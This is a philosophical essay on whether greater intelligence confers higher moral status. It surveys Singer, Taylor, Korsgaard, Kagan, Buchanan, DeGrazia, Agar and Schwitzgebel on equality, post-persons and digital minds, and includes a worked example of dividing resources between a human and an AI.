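Singer avoids the search for a shared property by treating equality as a rule about how to act, not as a description of people. The rule is to give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. Schmidtz mentions Lawrence Johnson's question of whether it is worse to cause someone pain if they have won a Nobel Prize. Under Singer's rule, it is not. If a dentist has one dose of painkiller and two patients, whose pains are 8 and 6 on the same scale, the dose should go to the patient in more pain, even if the other has won the prize.

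The moral weight of an interest can be thought of as its size multiplied by a factor for the status of whoever has it. Singer sets this factor at 1 for every being that can feel. On the graded view, it rises with intelligence. Arneson describes a position between these two, Threshold Utilitarianism, in which the factor is higher for beings above some cognitive level. A child's pleasure in a piece of candy would then count for more than a monkey's, even if the two pleasures were exactly alike. This fits common sense better than Singer's rule, but it brings back the question of why the factor should not keep rising.

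Singer's rule gives equal weight to equal interests, so no discovery about ability can upset it. But beings may not have equal interests. Singer thinks that the life of a self-aware being who can plan for the future is more valuable than the life of a being who cannot. Arneson observes that this may bring back elitism, since a creative genius may have richer and more complex interests than an ordinary person, just as an ordinary person has richer interests than a baboon. If proving a theorem would add 100 units of value to a mathematician's life, a season's fishing would add 5 to her neighbour's, and the same grant would pay for either, then under Singer's rule the mathematician should get it.

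As Arneson says, how far this goes depends on the theory of value one combines with Singer's rule of equal consideration. If only pleasure counts, and pleasures differ only in amount, the neighbour could easily have the stronger claim. If the highest intellectual achievements outweigh everything else, most people's interests will hardly matter. Intelligence then doesn't give a being's interests extra weight through higher status, but it greatly affects how large those interests are. Singer's rule is therefore a good defence against the claim that a being's pain counts for more just because it is cleverer, but it doesn't stop people's interests from being outweighed by those of a being whose interests really are larger.

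The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer went further than Singer in favouring complex minds. *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (James Anderson, 1993) discusses his proposal that one may sacrifice a creature's basic interests, those it needs to survive, to another creature's serious interests if the second has psychological capacities that the first lacks. VanDeVeer favours the more complex mind because it can suffer a kind of loss that simpler creatures cannot. Anderson asks why that loss should count for so much when the simpler creature is losing everything. He imagines someone who cuts down the oldest elm he can find to satisfy his curiosity about how long elms live. Singer would reply that an elm feels nothing and so has no interests, but Anderson's question also applies to animals that do feel. VanDeVeer's rule does not mention humans, so it would also allow humans' basic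 interests to be sacrificed to the serious interests of a being with psychological capacities that humans lack.

### Taylor's denial that humans are superior

In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor (1981) extended equality beyond beings that can feel to all living things, with an environmental ethics modelled on respect for persons. The essay starts from the idea that every organism has a good of its own, so a bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, whether or not the tree is aware of it. Taylor left open whether some machines might also have a good of their own, and suggested in a note that people might come to see machines that work like human brains as proper subjects of moral concern.

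His argument, as Anderson and Schmidtz report it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are members of the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things.
2. All species, including humans, depend on one another within a single system.
3. Every organism is an individual pursuing its own good in its own way.
4. So humans are not inherently superior to other living things.
5. So all living things have the same inherent worth.

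Taylor thought that anyone who accepted the first three statements would find it unreasonable to keep believing in human superiority, though he did not claim that the argument was deductively valid. He also relied heavily on a separate argument, in which he distinguished two things that people might mean by human superiority.

People who call humans superior might mean that humans have greater merit. Humans are better mathematicians than monkeys, but monkeys are better climbers, and a cheetah that ran as slowly as a human would not survive. People rank mathematics above climbing because of its importance in human civilisation, but Taylor thinks it makes little sense to judge a monkey by that standard when we could judge it by what is good for monkeys. It makes no more sense to call humans morally superior to monkeys. Only moral agents can be morally good or bad, and monkeys are not moral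 agents, so they can't do badly by moral standards, just as a monkey that has never entered a chess tournament isn't a poor chess player.

People who call humans superior might mean that humans have greater inherent worth. Taylor traces the idea of degrees of worth to societies with hereditary classes, where an aristocrat ranked above a peasant by birth, regardless of merit. Democracies have rejected that idea for humans, and he thinks people who claim higher worth simply for being born human are repeating it. He also considers three older arguments for the claim. The Greeks praised humans as rational animals, but Taylor objects that reason is valuable for the human way of life and that other creatures flourish without it. Descartes and his followers gave humans an immaterial soul, but did not show why having one makes a being worth more. The Christian picture of a chain of being, with humans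 below the angels and above the beasts, depends on a theology that Taylor rejects.

The comparison with aristocracy works against someone who bases superiority on species alone. It works less well against someone who bases it on intelligence, because that person is not appealing to birth. To answer them, Taylor needs both his point about standards and his claim that worth does not depend on merit.

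Lombardi (1983), in *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, agreed that all living things have inherent worth but argued that some have more than others. In Anderson's reconstruction of the argument, types of living things differ in the range of their capacities, a greater range brings greater inherent worth, and humans have a greater range than animals or plants, so humans have greater worth. Lombardi thought it natural that if capacities give a being worth at all, more capacities should give it more.

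In *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?*, Taylor (1984) replied that Lombardi had explained how one could think of humans as having greater worth, but had given no reason to believe that they do. According to Anderson, Taylor accepted all of Lombardi's argument except the link between a wider range of capacities and greater worth. In Taylor's view, an organism has worth because its capacities are organised so that it has a good of its own. An organism either has such a good or does not, so its worth does not grow with each added capacity. To say that one organism has more worth would be to say that its good deserves to be realised more than another's, and Taylor thought that merely having a good could not support this claim.

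Anderson thinks Taylor gets this result only by recognising a single kind of value. Being nourished, having one's desires satisfied and having knowledge are different kinds of good. If inherent worth is only what a being needs to count morally at all, other values may still distinguish the beings that count. Anderson therefore calls the members of one species superior to those of another if they have more goods proper to them, as in his comparison of swine and "swine-plus". He has to add that not every capacity brings a good, since otherwise a flying fish would be superior to a herring, and he gives only a rough account of which capacities do. But superiority in his sense is compatible with giving equal weight to similar interests, so the interests of prairie dogs should sometimes prevail over those of humans. By the same reasoning, an AI with more goods proper to it than humans have would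 be superior to them in Anderson's sense but would still have no general right to subordinate them.

Schmidtz instead objects to the step from "not superior" to "equal". Someone who denies that humans are superior could conclude that they are inferior, or that humans and other living things cannot be compared. He also argues that choosing a property all living things share, and ignoring those only some have, is at least as arbitrary as favouring humans. He finds it incredible that killing a cow should be no worse than killing a potato.

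Critics also accuse Taylor of not believing his own conclusion. In his later book *Respect for Nature*, he allows people to harm wild animals and plants for the sake of civilisation and high culture, if they choose the course with the fewest wrongs. Anderson notes that this would permit a town to destroy a prairie dog colony to build a library, if there were no better site. The prairie dogs would lose their lives for an interest that humans could survive without. *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value* finds a similar pattern in Singer and in the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan, who also begin with equality and end with policies that favour humans.

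Schmidtz partly defends Taylor by arguing that a soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life need not think the enemy inferior, and neither need someone who kills an attacking bear. This defence doesn't extend to the library, which isn't necessary for survival. If Taylor permits the library, he seems to be giving human interests extra weight. That is an objection to treating prairie dogs and humans as equals, but one can give up that part of his theory and keep his distinction between merit and worth, which is the part relevant to ranking people by intelligence.

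### Korsgaard on importance

Taylor asked for whom human capacities are valuable. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, made a similar question central to *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that anything important must be important to someone, meaning a creature for whom things can go well or badly. So if someone says that humans are more important than other animals, we should ask to whom. Humans may well be more important to humans, but a rabbit's life is important to the rabbit, and there is no standpoint independent of every creature from which the human's life is more important. If she is right, no creature is absolutely more important than another, and greater intelligence would not change that.

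Korsgaard argues that reason gives humans moral duties that other animals do not have, but does not make what is good for humans matter more. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to take it into account. In her view, they do this because things can be good or bad for them, not because they are good at reasoning. Things can be good or bad for other animals too, so consistency requires people to treat those animals as ends in themselves.

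A defender of the graded view can restate it without the word "important" by saying that anyone able to act on moral reasons has a stronger reason to save a human than to save a rabbit. This claim is about what agents should do, so it doesn't require a standpoint that belongs to nobody. Korsgaard's remark about importance therefore doesn't refute it, and she has to rely on her Kantian argument. But one can accept that rabbits are ends in themselves and still doubt that all such ends have equally strong claims. Suppose a firefighter can carry either a child or a rabbit out of a burning house. Hearing that each life is important to the one living it doesn't help her choose. She might save the child out of loyalty to her own species, but most people would expect a visitor from another planet to save the child too.

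### People with severe cognitive disabilities

McMahan discusses people with cognitive impairments so severe and so early that they have never been capable of self-consciousness or rational thought and seem to lack the potential for either. These people, a much narrower group than people with learning disabilities, appear to have mental capacities no higher than those of some animals. If humans have a higher status than animals because of their higher mental capacities, these people do not have that status. One must then accept that conclusion, raise the status of the animals, or find some other basis for human worth.

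Rawls's answer does the least for people below the minimum. He held that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice, but he set aside whether it is necessary and admitted that people who permanently lack it might present a difficulty. Carter's argument doesn't help them either, because opacity respect applies only to people above the minimum. Neither view implies that people below it may be mistreated, but any protection they receive must come from some other part of morality.

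Singer's rule covers everyone who can feel, so the pain of people who lack self-awareness or the ability to plan counts exactly as much as anyone else's. But the rule gives these people no advantage over an animal with similar interests. Since Singer also thinks self-awareness and planning make a life more valuable, he has to say that they lose less by dying than others do. Many people find this the least acceptable part of his view. He would answer that their reaction shows how strongly they favour their own species.

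On Taylor's view, people with severe disabilities have the same worth as everyone else because each of them is alive and has a good of their own, but a willow has the same worth for the same reason. Korsgaard's answer is probably the most attractive of the four here. She holds that these people are ends in themselves because things can be good or bad for them. She also objects to comparing them with animals one capacity at a time. A healthy rabbit gets on well without reason because the rest of its nature suits it to live that way. A human being without reason lacks something that the human way of life depends on, and so needs help that the rabbit does not. This gives people a strong reason to help, but it does not show that the person is worth more than the rabbit, and Korsgaard does not claim that they are.

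### Dignity grounded in being human

Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to consider individual capacities at all. Schmidtz suggests that someone who thinks humans are superior might argue that rationality is a reason to respect humanity as a type, and so to respect every human, including those who are not rational. People already make decisions about types. For example, a laboratory may plan to use mice rather than chimpanzees without first testing each animal's intelligence.

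Treating individuals according to their type is a sensible way to plan experiments, but it is less convincing as an account of worth, since researchers rely on types partly because they know little about the individuals. McMahan asks why the nature of some individuals should determine how to treat others who do not share it. He says it is "opaque" to him how belonging to the same biological kind could have this effect.

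Rahul Kumar, to whom McMahan is replying, can avoid the question by saying that all humans share the relevant nature. On one reading of his view, every human is internally directed towards rational self-government, even if something prevents its development. McMahan replies that this depends on how a severe impairment arises. Sometimes a person has normal genes for brain growth, but something blocks their action. The potential for reason is present at first, but seems to disappear once the brain has grown abnormally, because the genes cannot rebuild it. In other cases the genes themselves are defective, and McMahan doubts that such a person was ever directed towards rationality. Kumar considers the lack of those genes a misfortune for a human but not for an animal, which many people will find plausible. But on this reading his view requires a fact about what is inside the individual, and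 it is hard to derive one from this claim about misfortune.

The Catholic Church grounds human dignity in people's relation to God. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, warns that treating the two as too closely equivalent can lead to valuing people for the work they can do. It teaches that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills, cognitive or technological achievements, or success. The note adds that people keep this dignity when they cannot use their abilities, as with unborn children, the unconscious and older people who are suffering. If this is true, it solves the equality problem, since everyone is equally created in God's image in the sense the note intends.

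The religious argument for human worth will not persuade those who reject its theology, and Taylor thought the difficulties in the traditional religious hierarchy of beings could not be overcome. Secular versions, in which being human matters for its own sake, have to account for Arneson's slime-like aliens. Their defenders can say that being human is sufficient but not necessary for full worth, so the aliens might have it on some other basis. A human's worth would then not fall because another human or a machine did better on an intelligence test, though this would not by itself rule out a being with higher worth than humans.

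## Whether a being could matter more than a person

Philosophers call the moral status of ordinary adult humans "full", as if nothing could have more. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, compares the word to a fuel gauge that tops out at that mark. But people who put humans above dogs usually give a reason for doing so, and the same reason may put something else above humans:

1. Persons have a higher moral status than dogs.
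2. They have it because of their greater mental capacities.
3. Some being could exceed persons in those capacities as far as persons exceed dogs.
4. So that being would have a higher moral status than persons.

Anyone who accepts the argument thinks post-persons are possible. The argument matters even if none exist, because if it is sound, their absence is the only reason humans rank highest.

Steps 1 to 3 don't quite establish step 4. In those steps, one difference in capacity brings one difference in status, but step 4 requires a general rule that greater capacity keeps raising status above the human level. Status might instead rise with capacity only up to the level of persons. Opponents can therefore accept all three premises and still deny that any being could have a higher status than a person. They can also reject step 1 and hold that dogs and persons have equal status.

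### Kagan's sliding scale

In his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Shelly Kagan defends a graded view that supplies the missing rule. In one argument about fair shares, he supposes that the most comfortable mouse in the world has a welfare of 2 and a homeless man has a welfare of 40. If equality matters, and the mouse has as strong a claim to it as the man, we should take from the man and give to the mouse for as long as the mouse benefits. Kagan finds such results incredible and concludes that people have stronger claims to a share than animals do, and that some animals have stronger claims than others.

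Kagan argues that a being's status also affects how much its welfare adds to the value of an outcome. In the simplest formula, welfare is multiplied by status. Singer sets this multiplier at 1 for every being that can feel, while Kagan lets it vary. If a dog's status is 0.3 and a person's is 1, a benefit of size 10 counts as 3 for the dog and 10 for the person.

The formula also works for a status above 1. The same benefit would count as 40 if it went to a being with a status of 4. Such a being could also use the argument about fair shares. If its kind normally reached a welfare of 2,000 and no human exceeded 100, it might find it incredible that it should give up its comforts until humans caught up. People who accept Kagan's reasoning about the mouse would have little ground to object.

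The graded view has trouble accounting for human equality even if no superior being exists, since some people have more of the relevant capacities than others. Kagan suggests that practical moral rules have to use a few broad levels of status, which would put all ordinary people on the same level. This is a reasonable point about rules, but it makes human equality partly a matter of convenience, and a being with capacities far enough beyond ours would still get its own level.

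### Buchanan's ceiling

Allen Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), an article about people who might improve themselves by genetic or other technical means, treats personhood as the highest moral status. Buchanan thinks of a person as a being with practical rationality, who can give reasons, heed the reasons of others and answer for what it does. In passages that Nicholas Agar quotes at length in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan holds that once a being has this capacity, "how well one reasons practically" makes no difference to its status. However much a person's reasoning improves, the result is "an enhanced person" with the same status as before. This extends Rawls's idea of a range property above the human range, so a superintelligence could reason better than a person without having a higher moral status.

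Buchanan also doubted that a higher status would have any content. On the view he favours, persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the general good, and it is hard to see how a being could have a higher status than that. McMahan replied that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people think it would be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if nothing else could stop the reactor from destroying a town. If it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 10,000 others, a post-person might be a being whom it is wrong to kill to save 10,000 humans, though perhaps not to save a million. This gives higher status a definite meaning but leaves open whether any being could have it.

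David DeGrazia tried to describe beings that could matter more than people. In his story, set in 2145, careful genetic modification has produced a population whose members typically learn ten or twelve languages and remember their early childhood clearly. They notice, almost without effort, how their upbringing and surroundings push them towards particular thoughts. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they treat it as a psychological disorder. They have no contempt for unenhanced people but tend to see them as different in kind, much as people see animals.

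DeGrazia imagines a debate among post-persons. Some argue that only reliable moral agents are nearly inviolable, and that ordinary people overrated themselves when they claimed this protection. Others hold that being a person is enough. A third group thinks that everything that can feel has the same status. DeGrazia is unsure who is right, but he claims that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals.

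One objection is that persons and post-persons can both answer for their conduct, while dogs can't. DeGrazia replies that this ability also comes in degrees. A well-trained dog can learn not to bite the family's friends, and a small child can learn not to hit, so each is accountable for a little of what it does. If persons can treat a dog's accountability as too slight to count, post-persons can treat persons' accountability the same way.

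Buchanan replied that the beings in the story would be more morally admirable than we are but would not have a higher moral status. In Darwall's terms, they would deserve more appraisal respect than we do, but the same recognition respect. Buchanan also held that even the cleverest dog is not accountable for reasons at all, so we train it rather than reason with it as we would with a person.

He then put a dilemma to DeGrazia. If any increase in accountability raises status, there will be indefinitely many statuses, and ordinary people will have different ones. If only a large increase raises it, DeGrazia has to say where the second threshold lies, and he has no account of that.

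The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Buchanan allows that there may be borderline cases of personhood and so can't draw his own line exactly either. His better point is that crossing the line changes how a being may be treated. Once a being can respond to reasons, others may no longer handle it like an object, they need a special justification to coerce it, and it makes sense to blame it. DeGrazia would have to name duties of similar importance that begin only at the upper threshold. Greater reliability justifies some differences in treatment, but these don't require a difference in status. For example, a court gives less weight to the evidence of a witness who was drunk during the events, without implying that the witness matters less.

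DeGrazia can still say that persons drew the line just below themselves. That is a good reason for them to check their reasoning, though it doesn't show that the line is in the wrong place.

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that the ceiling view itself demotes humans. If full moral status is the highest there is, and post-persons have a higher status than ordinary persons, then post-persons have full status and humans have only partial status, like beings with rudimentary capacities. But Terrill defines post-persons as radically enhanced beings whose status is higher than ours, so his argument assumes what Buchanan denies. Buchanan can accept that radically enhanced beings may exist and refuse to call them post-persons. Our own capacities also wouldn't become rudimentary when something better appeared. A person who can understand and keep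 a promise can still do so after a more brilliant being arrives, and on Buchanan's view that ability gives the person full moral status.

DeGrazia's own tentative solution is to reject step 1. On his Interests Model, everything that can feel has moral status, and there are no levels of it. This seems to conflict with ordinary judgements about rescue. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four of them, nearly everyone, including defenders of animals, thinks the dog should go overboard. But the dog may have less to lose by dying, and that would be a reason to favour the people without ranking them higher. DeGrazia admits it is an open question whether such explanations can cover every case in which people should come first.

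### More of the same, or something new

Schwitzgebel distinguishes three ways a being might deserve more consideration than a human. It might have much more of some capacity that already matters morally, have a capacity that we lack and can't conceive of, or be impossible to count as one individual.

The egalitarian practice that Buchanan relies on is a challenge to the first way. Schwitzgebel notes that people don't usually give extra consideration to someone whose joys and sorrows are unusually intense or who is unusually rational. He therefore thinks that, to matter more, a superhuman would need either so much more of the capacity that the difference became one of kind, or enough to deserve greater weight in practice while its formal status stayed equal, as when utilitarians put humans before mice because humans can have richer experiences.

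Agar uses a language school to illustrate how a difference of degree could become one of kind. The school tests applicants and places them in an introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish class. Two students in the intermediate class may differ a good deal, but a larger difference would put them in separate classes. Agar calls this kind of threshold weak. Beyond a strong threshold, no further improvement makes a difference, however large. If personhood is a weak threshold and all ordinary people fall within its range, they are equals, but there could still be a higher class of beings.

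The equality of persons therefore isn't evidence about which kind of threshold personhood is, because persons would be equal under either kind. It would be evidence for a ceiling only if some people already had capacities well above the normal range and others still regarded them as equals. Geniuses don't meet this condition on Agar's view, because he counts the whole observed human range as moderate variation. His model lacks a reason for putting another threshold at any particular point. The school has such a reason, since a student who can't follow the advanced class will learn nothing there.

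Schwitzgebel's second route relies on a new kind of capacity rather than a further threshold on the same scale. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain, but humans can also consider and follow ethical norms. Some future being might have both capacities and a third that raised its standing above ours, even if we could no more understand that third capacity than a sea turtle could understand cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks that moral standing depends on only one thing, such as the ability to suffer, can reply that no additional capacity would count, but those who think it depends on several things have less reason to assume that humans have them all.

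Buchanan complained that nobody could say what the higher threshold would be like. Agar thinks we should expect this. If the missing capacity is a form of reasoning, then really understanding it would mean being able to do it, at least haltingly, just as someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem could reproduce the main steps of the proof. So anyone who could adequately describe the capacity that qualifies a being for post-personhood would already have it.

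This has an odd consequence that seems to favour humans. If a superintelligence could get us to understand the kind of reasoning that puts it on a higher level, we would be on that level too, so no human could both have the lower status and understand why. But this assumes that anyone who understands a kind of reasoning can also do it, which may be too strong. Many people understand what simultaneous interpreters do and why it is valuable, although they couldn't do it themselves.

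Since he can't describe the higher status, Agar argues for it by induction. We know of three statuses: rocks have none, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no obvious upper limit, so there is a vast range of possible minds above ours. He says it would be surprising if the small range we know contained three statuses and the rest contained no others. He compares this with the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because it exists on Earth, and claims his argument is stronger because it rests on three observations instead of one.

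Three observations are very few to generalize from, and it isn't clear that they form a series. Michael Hauskeller replied to Agar that talk of moral status is mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do affects it. On this reading, each step up has its own explanation. Sheep count because they can be hurt, and persons have further claims because they can make their own decisions and give and receive reasons. The earlier steps don't show that a similar explanation exists for a further one. Hauskeller concluded that there isn't enough reason to expect radically enhanced humans to have a higher status than unenhanced ones, though this doesn't rule out such a status.

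Agar also argues that we should defer to sincere beings of much greater intellect if they tell us that they have a higher status. He compares this to his belief that 0.999… equals 1, which he finds absurd but accepts because better mathematicians say so. The comparison is not very close, because the mathematicians gain nothing from the result and a student with enough patience can check the proof. Post-persons who claimed a higher status would have a stake in the answer, and by Agar's account we couldn't follow their reasons. Requiring sincerity doesn't help much, since many of the people who once defended natural slavery were probably sincere.

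### Beings that are hard to count

Schwitzgebel's third route does not require a being to have higher status than a person. He is attracted to the rule that each person counts as one, but the rule works only if we can tell how many persons there are. A future AI might divide into a hundred copies, let them live separately for a while, and merge them again. There may be no determinate answer to whether it should count as one, a hundred, or something in between. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might count it as one for some purposes and give it more weight for others.

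Suppose that one human and one such AI divide 100 units of some resource equally, so that each gets 50. If the AI first splits into a hundred copies, there are 101 claimants, and the human gets slightly less than one unit. The copies then merge and keep the rest. This division follows the rule of equal shares, and nobody has claimed to matter more than the human. A society with such beings would need to decide whether splitting creates new claims or whether the copies must divide the original's share among themselves.

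Schwitzgebel also describes a massive entity with many overlapping parts, whose total capacity is about that of several humans but which nobody can divide neatly into several minds. One could make a rough count and give it the consideration due to that many people, or treat it as a single complex being whose interests deserve more weight than one human's. The second description makes it sound superior, but in practice both might lead to much the same treatment.

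### Persons without feelings

Most philosophers who discuss the moral status of AI start from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's later political philosophy. Rawls held there that a being is a full and equal member of society in matters of justice if and only if it has the two moral powers that make up moral personality: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine with no experiences could in principle be a person with the same status as ours.

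They don't believe that present systems have these powers, and they doubt that future ones will develop them unless someone designs them to. One reason is that the powers have to last. A person exercises them over a whole life, whereas a single run of a language model may be over in minutes. But a machine wouldn't have to be superintelligent to be a person, because it would only need to match ordinary humans in the relevant respects.

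Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that human dignity rests on our higher faculties and not on "the qualities we share with shrimp". To the objection that what matters about a machine is whether it can suffer, they reply that treating a person as merely sentient would itself be a serious wrong, since people owe one another more than good feelings.

Rawls's condition is a threshold for equal membership, so their account does not support giving any being a higher rank. A superintelligence would be a full and equal person if it had the two moral powers, and otherwise would not be a person in this sense, however well it reasoned. Equal standing need not mean identical treatment, though. They consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons: adding sentience to Rawls's conditions, abandoning his conception of the person, giving such machines the same rights as humans, or accepting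 them as persons but working out anew what such different persons would owe each other. They tentatively choose the last, because machines would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing, and why they would cooperate. One might hesitate to extend existing rights unchanged, for example, because an AI with the right to vote could copy itself before an election.

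Rawls meant his conception to be political. He wanted to show how citizens who disagree about minds, souls and the meaning of life can treat each other fairly, without taking sides on those questions himself. His conception is therefore a good guide to what a liberal society should do, but less obviously a guide to inherent worth. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that a being is an end in itself because things can be good or bad for it, and many people doubt that anything can be good or bad for a machine that feels nothing. They might grant such a machine a citizen's rights for Rawls's reasons and still think that switching it off harms nobody.

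### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar thinks that post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. He assumes that they would treat ordinary people exactly as ordinary people deserved, without cruelty, and argues that even this would be bad enough to make the risk unacceptable.

He starts by distinguishing emergencies from opportunities. In a supreme emergency, it may be right to sacrifice a few people to save a great many. But medical researchers may not kill a few people in experiments, even for a discovery that would greatly benefit others, so there seem to be no supreme opportunities that permit sacrificing persons for the sake of other persons. People think such opportunities do permit sacrificing animals, and they run painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases.

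Something about people, such as their ability to reason, might protect them from the same fate, and that protection would survive the arrival of post-persons. Or people might be protected only because nobody has a higher status than they do, in which case creating post-persons would remove the protection. Agar favours the second explanation because other gaps in status seem to permit this kind of use. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we use monkeys for our own benefit. Post-persons descended from humans might even find humans especially useful in medical experiments, for the same reason human researchers find monkeys useful.

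Agar expects little in return for these losses. Monkeys have contributed much to Parkinson's research, but doctors would offer an expensive new treatment to a monkey only after every human patient had received it. He therefore describes post-persons as especially needy beings, whose needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so we can avoid those needs by not creating them. He compares the case to climate change, where a harm doesn't have to be certain to justify precautions against it.

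The second explanation makes a person's protection oddly dependent on who else is around. If a post-person with a kidney disease moved to town, doctors would be allowed to use a patient in a lethal experiment that was forbidden the day before, even though nothing about the patient had changed. Kantians will find the first explanation more natural, since they think the patient's own rational nature rules out such use. The carrots and monkeys don't count against the first explanation, because they don't have that nature.

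Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but disputes the rest of Agar's argument. Agar infers from what has happened to monkeys that post-persons would leave us worse off. But humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar has assumed that post-persons would never mistreat us. Douglas argues that the right comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only as morality permits. If morality requires people to generously compensate the animals they use, monkeys in that world might be no worse off because humans exist. By the same reasoning, we might be no worse off if post-persons existed.

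Douglas argues that even if humans did lose overall, other considerations might outweigh the loss. He imagines a godlike observer looking at an Earth that has all its present animals but no persons. Adding persons would make life worse for the animals, partly because people would sacrifice some of them. But many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. Post-persons might have richer lives still. And if existing people became post-persons through enhancement, they would gain, since they would become harder to sacrifice.

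The observer's case is uncomfortable for humans who side with Agar, because if it is wrong to create post-persons, it would apparently have been wrong to create us. They could answer that the observer stands outside the world and owes the animals nothing in particular, while we would be deciding for our fellow humans. But Agar's argument doesn't rest on that difference. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports that the philosopher Ingmar Persson accused him of bias towards mere persons, arguing that if post-persons do only what morality allows, there can be no moral objection to the sacrifices they impose. Agar answered with Rawls's idea that justice gives priority to the worst off. Mere persons would be the worst off in a society with both groups, so it is better not to create post-persons. If that priority extends across levels of status, however, it should cover the monkeys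 too.

Douglas (2013) argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that enhancement might leave ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of this immunity across beings any worse. Someone who objects only because humans would lose the top position would need to explain why it is fairer for humans to hold it than for post-persons to. Hauskeller doubts that enhancement would raise anyone's moral status, but adds that creating post-persons would not be wrong even if it did.

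Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, calls it "a source of genuine wonder" that scientists, and now philosophers, contemplate their own obsolescence so willingly. People do have good self-interested reasons not to create beings with a prior claim on everything they need, and a government that answers to its citizens may act on those reasons. But people's preferences don't determine whether such beings would have that claim.

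If very capable beings existed, people might have to act without knowing those beings' moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* discusses a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior post-human. She is unsure whether the two have equal moral status or the post-human's is higher. Saving the post-human would not be wrong in either case, but saving the human would be wrong if the post-human's status is higher, so the chapter concludes that she should save the post-human.

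The reasoning works only because no possibility on her list favours the human. If a machine replaces the post-human, she should probably add the possibility that it has no moral status. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the two are equal, a 10 per cent chance that the machine ranks higher and a 20 per cent chance that it has no status. Saving the machine, which could mean letting a person die for the sake of an object, is then twice as likely to be a mistake as saving the human.

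### Higher status or stronger interests

DeGrazia's Interests Model has no levels, so nothing could outrank a person. Douglas pointed out in a comment on DeGrazia that this may be less reassuring than it seems, because one being could still have more or stronger interests than another, even though equal interests would get equal weight, as they do under Singer's rule. The beings of 2145 would probably have far more at stake in their lives than we do.

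The standard example is the utility monster, which Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare. The monster gains far more welfare from whatever others give up than they lose by giving it up. Utilitarians would apparently have to give everything to the monster, even though they regard it as everyone's equal, and Nozick thought this conclusion was absurd.

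Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that advanced AI could make such beings real. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain and so fit more experience into a day, need very little to live on, or have more intense pleasures than any human. It could also copy itself in far less time than it takes to raise a child. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries, who get more welfare from the same resources, from super-patients, whose interests would count for more because of their higher moral status. One being could be both. If welfare consists in feelings, a machine that felt nothing could be neither a super-beneficiary nor a utility monster, although Howells-Whitaker and Lazar might still call it a person. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the machine could perhaps be all three.

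Suppose a human and an AI with equal moral status have 100 units of a resource to share. The human's welfare from *x* units is √*x*, and the AI's welfare from *y* units is 3√*y*. Both have diminishing returns, but the AI gets three times as much welfare as the human from any given amount.

Total welfare is greatest when an extra unit would do as much good for the human as for the AI. If the human has *x* units and the AI has *y*, an extra unit adds about 1/(2√*x*) to the human's welfare and 3/(2√*y*) to the AI's. These are equal when √*y* is three times √*x*, so *y* is nine times *x*. The human therefore gets 10 of the 100 units and the AI gets 90, whereas equal shares would give them 50 each. If the aim is equal welfare, the human gets 90 and the AI gets 10, because the AI does as well on 10 units as the human does on 90.

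| Rule | Human's units | AI's units | Human's welfare | AI's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| Equal welfare | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| Greatest total, with the AI's welfare counted double | 2.7 | 97.3 | 1.6 | 29.6 | 31.2 |

The last row adds higher status for the AI, using Kagan's multiplier. When each unit of the AI's welfare counts twice, *y* has to be 36 times *x*, and the human's share falls from 10 to about 2.7. Total welfare also falls slightly, because the human loses about 1.5 and the AI gains only about 1.1. Whether someone accepts that loss or considers it a waste depends on whether they believe the AI has higher status.

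An AI with the same welfare function as the human and three times the human's status would also get 90 units, so nobody could tell from the division alone whether status or efficiency explained it. The two have different effects when the stakes are equal. Suppose the human and the AI have equally strong pains and there is only one dose of painkiller. A super-beneficiary with equal status has no better claim to the dose than the human, but a being with higher status does.

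The human's share of 10 units depends on the AI benefiting less from each additional unit. If the AI's welfare were 3*y*, so that the hundredth unit helped it as much as the first, total welfare would be greatest when the human had only 1/36 of a unit. This case is much closer to Nozick's utility monster.

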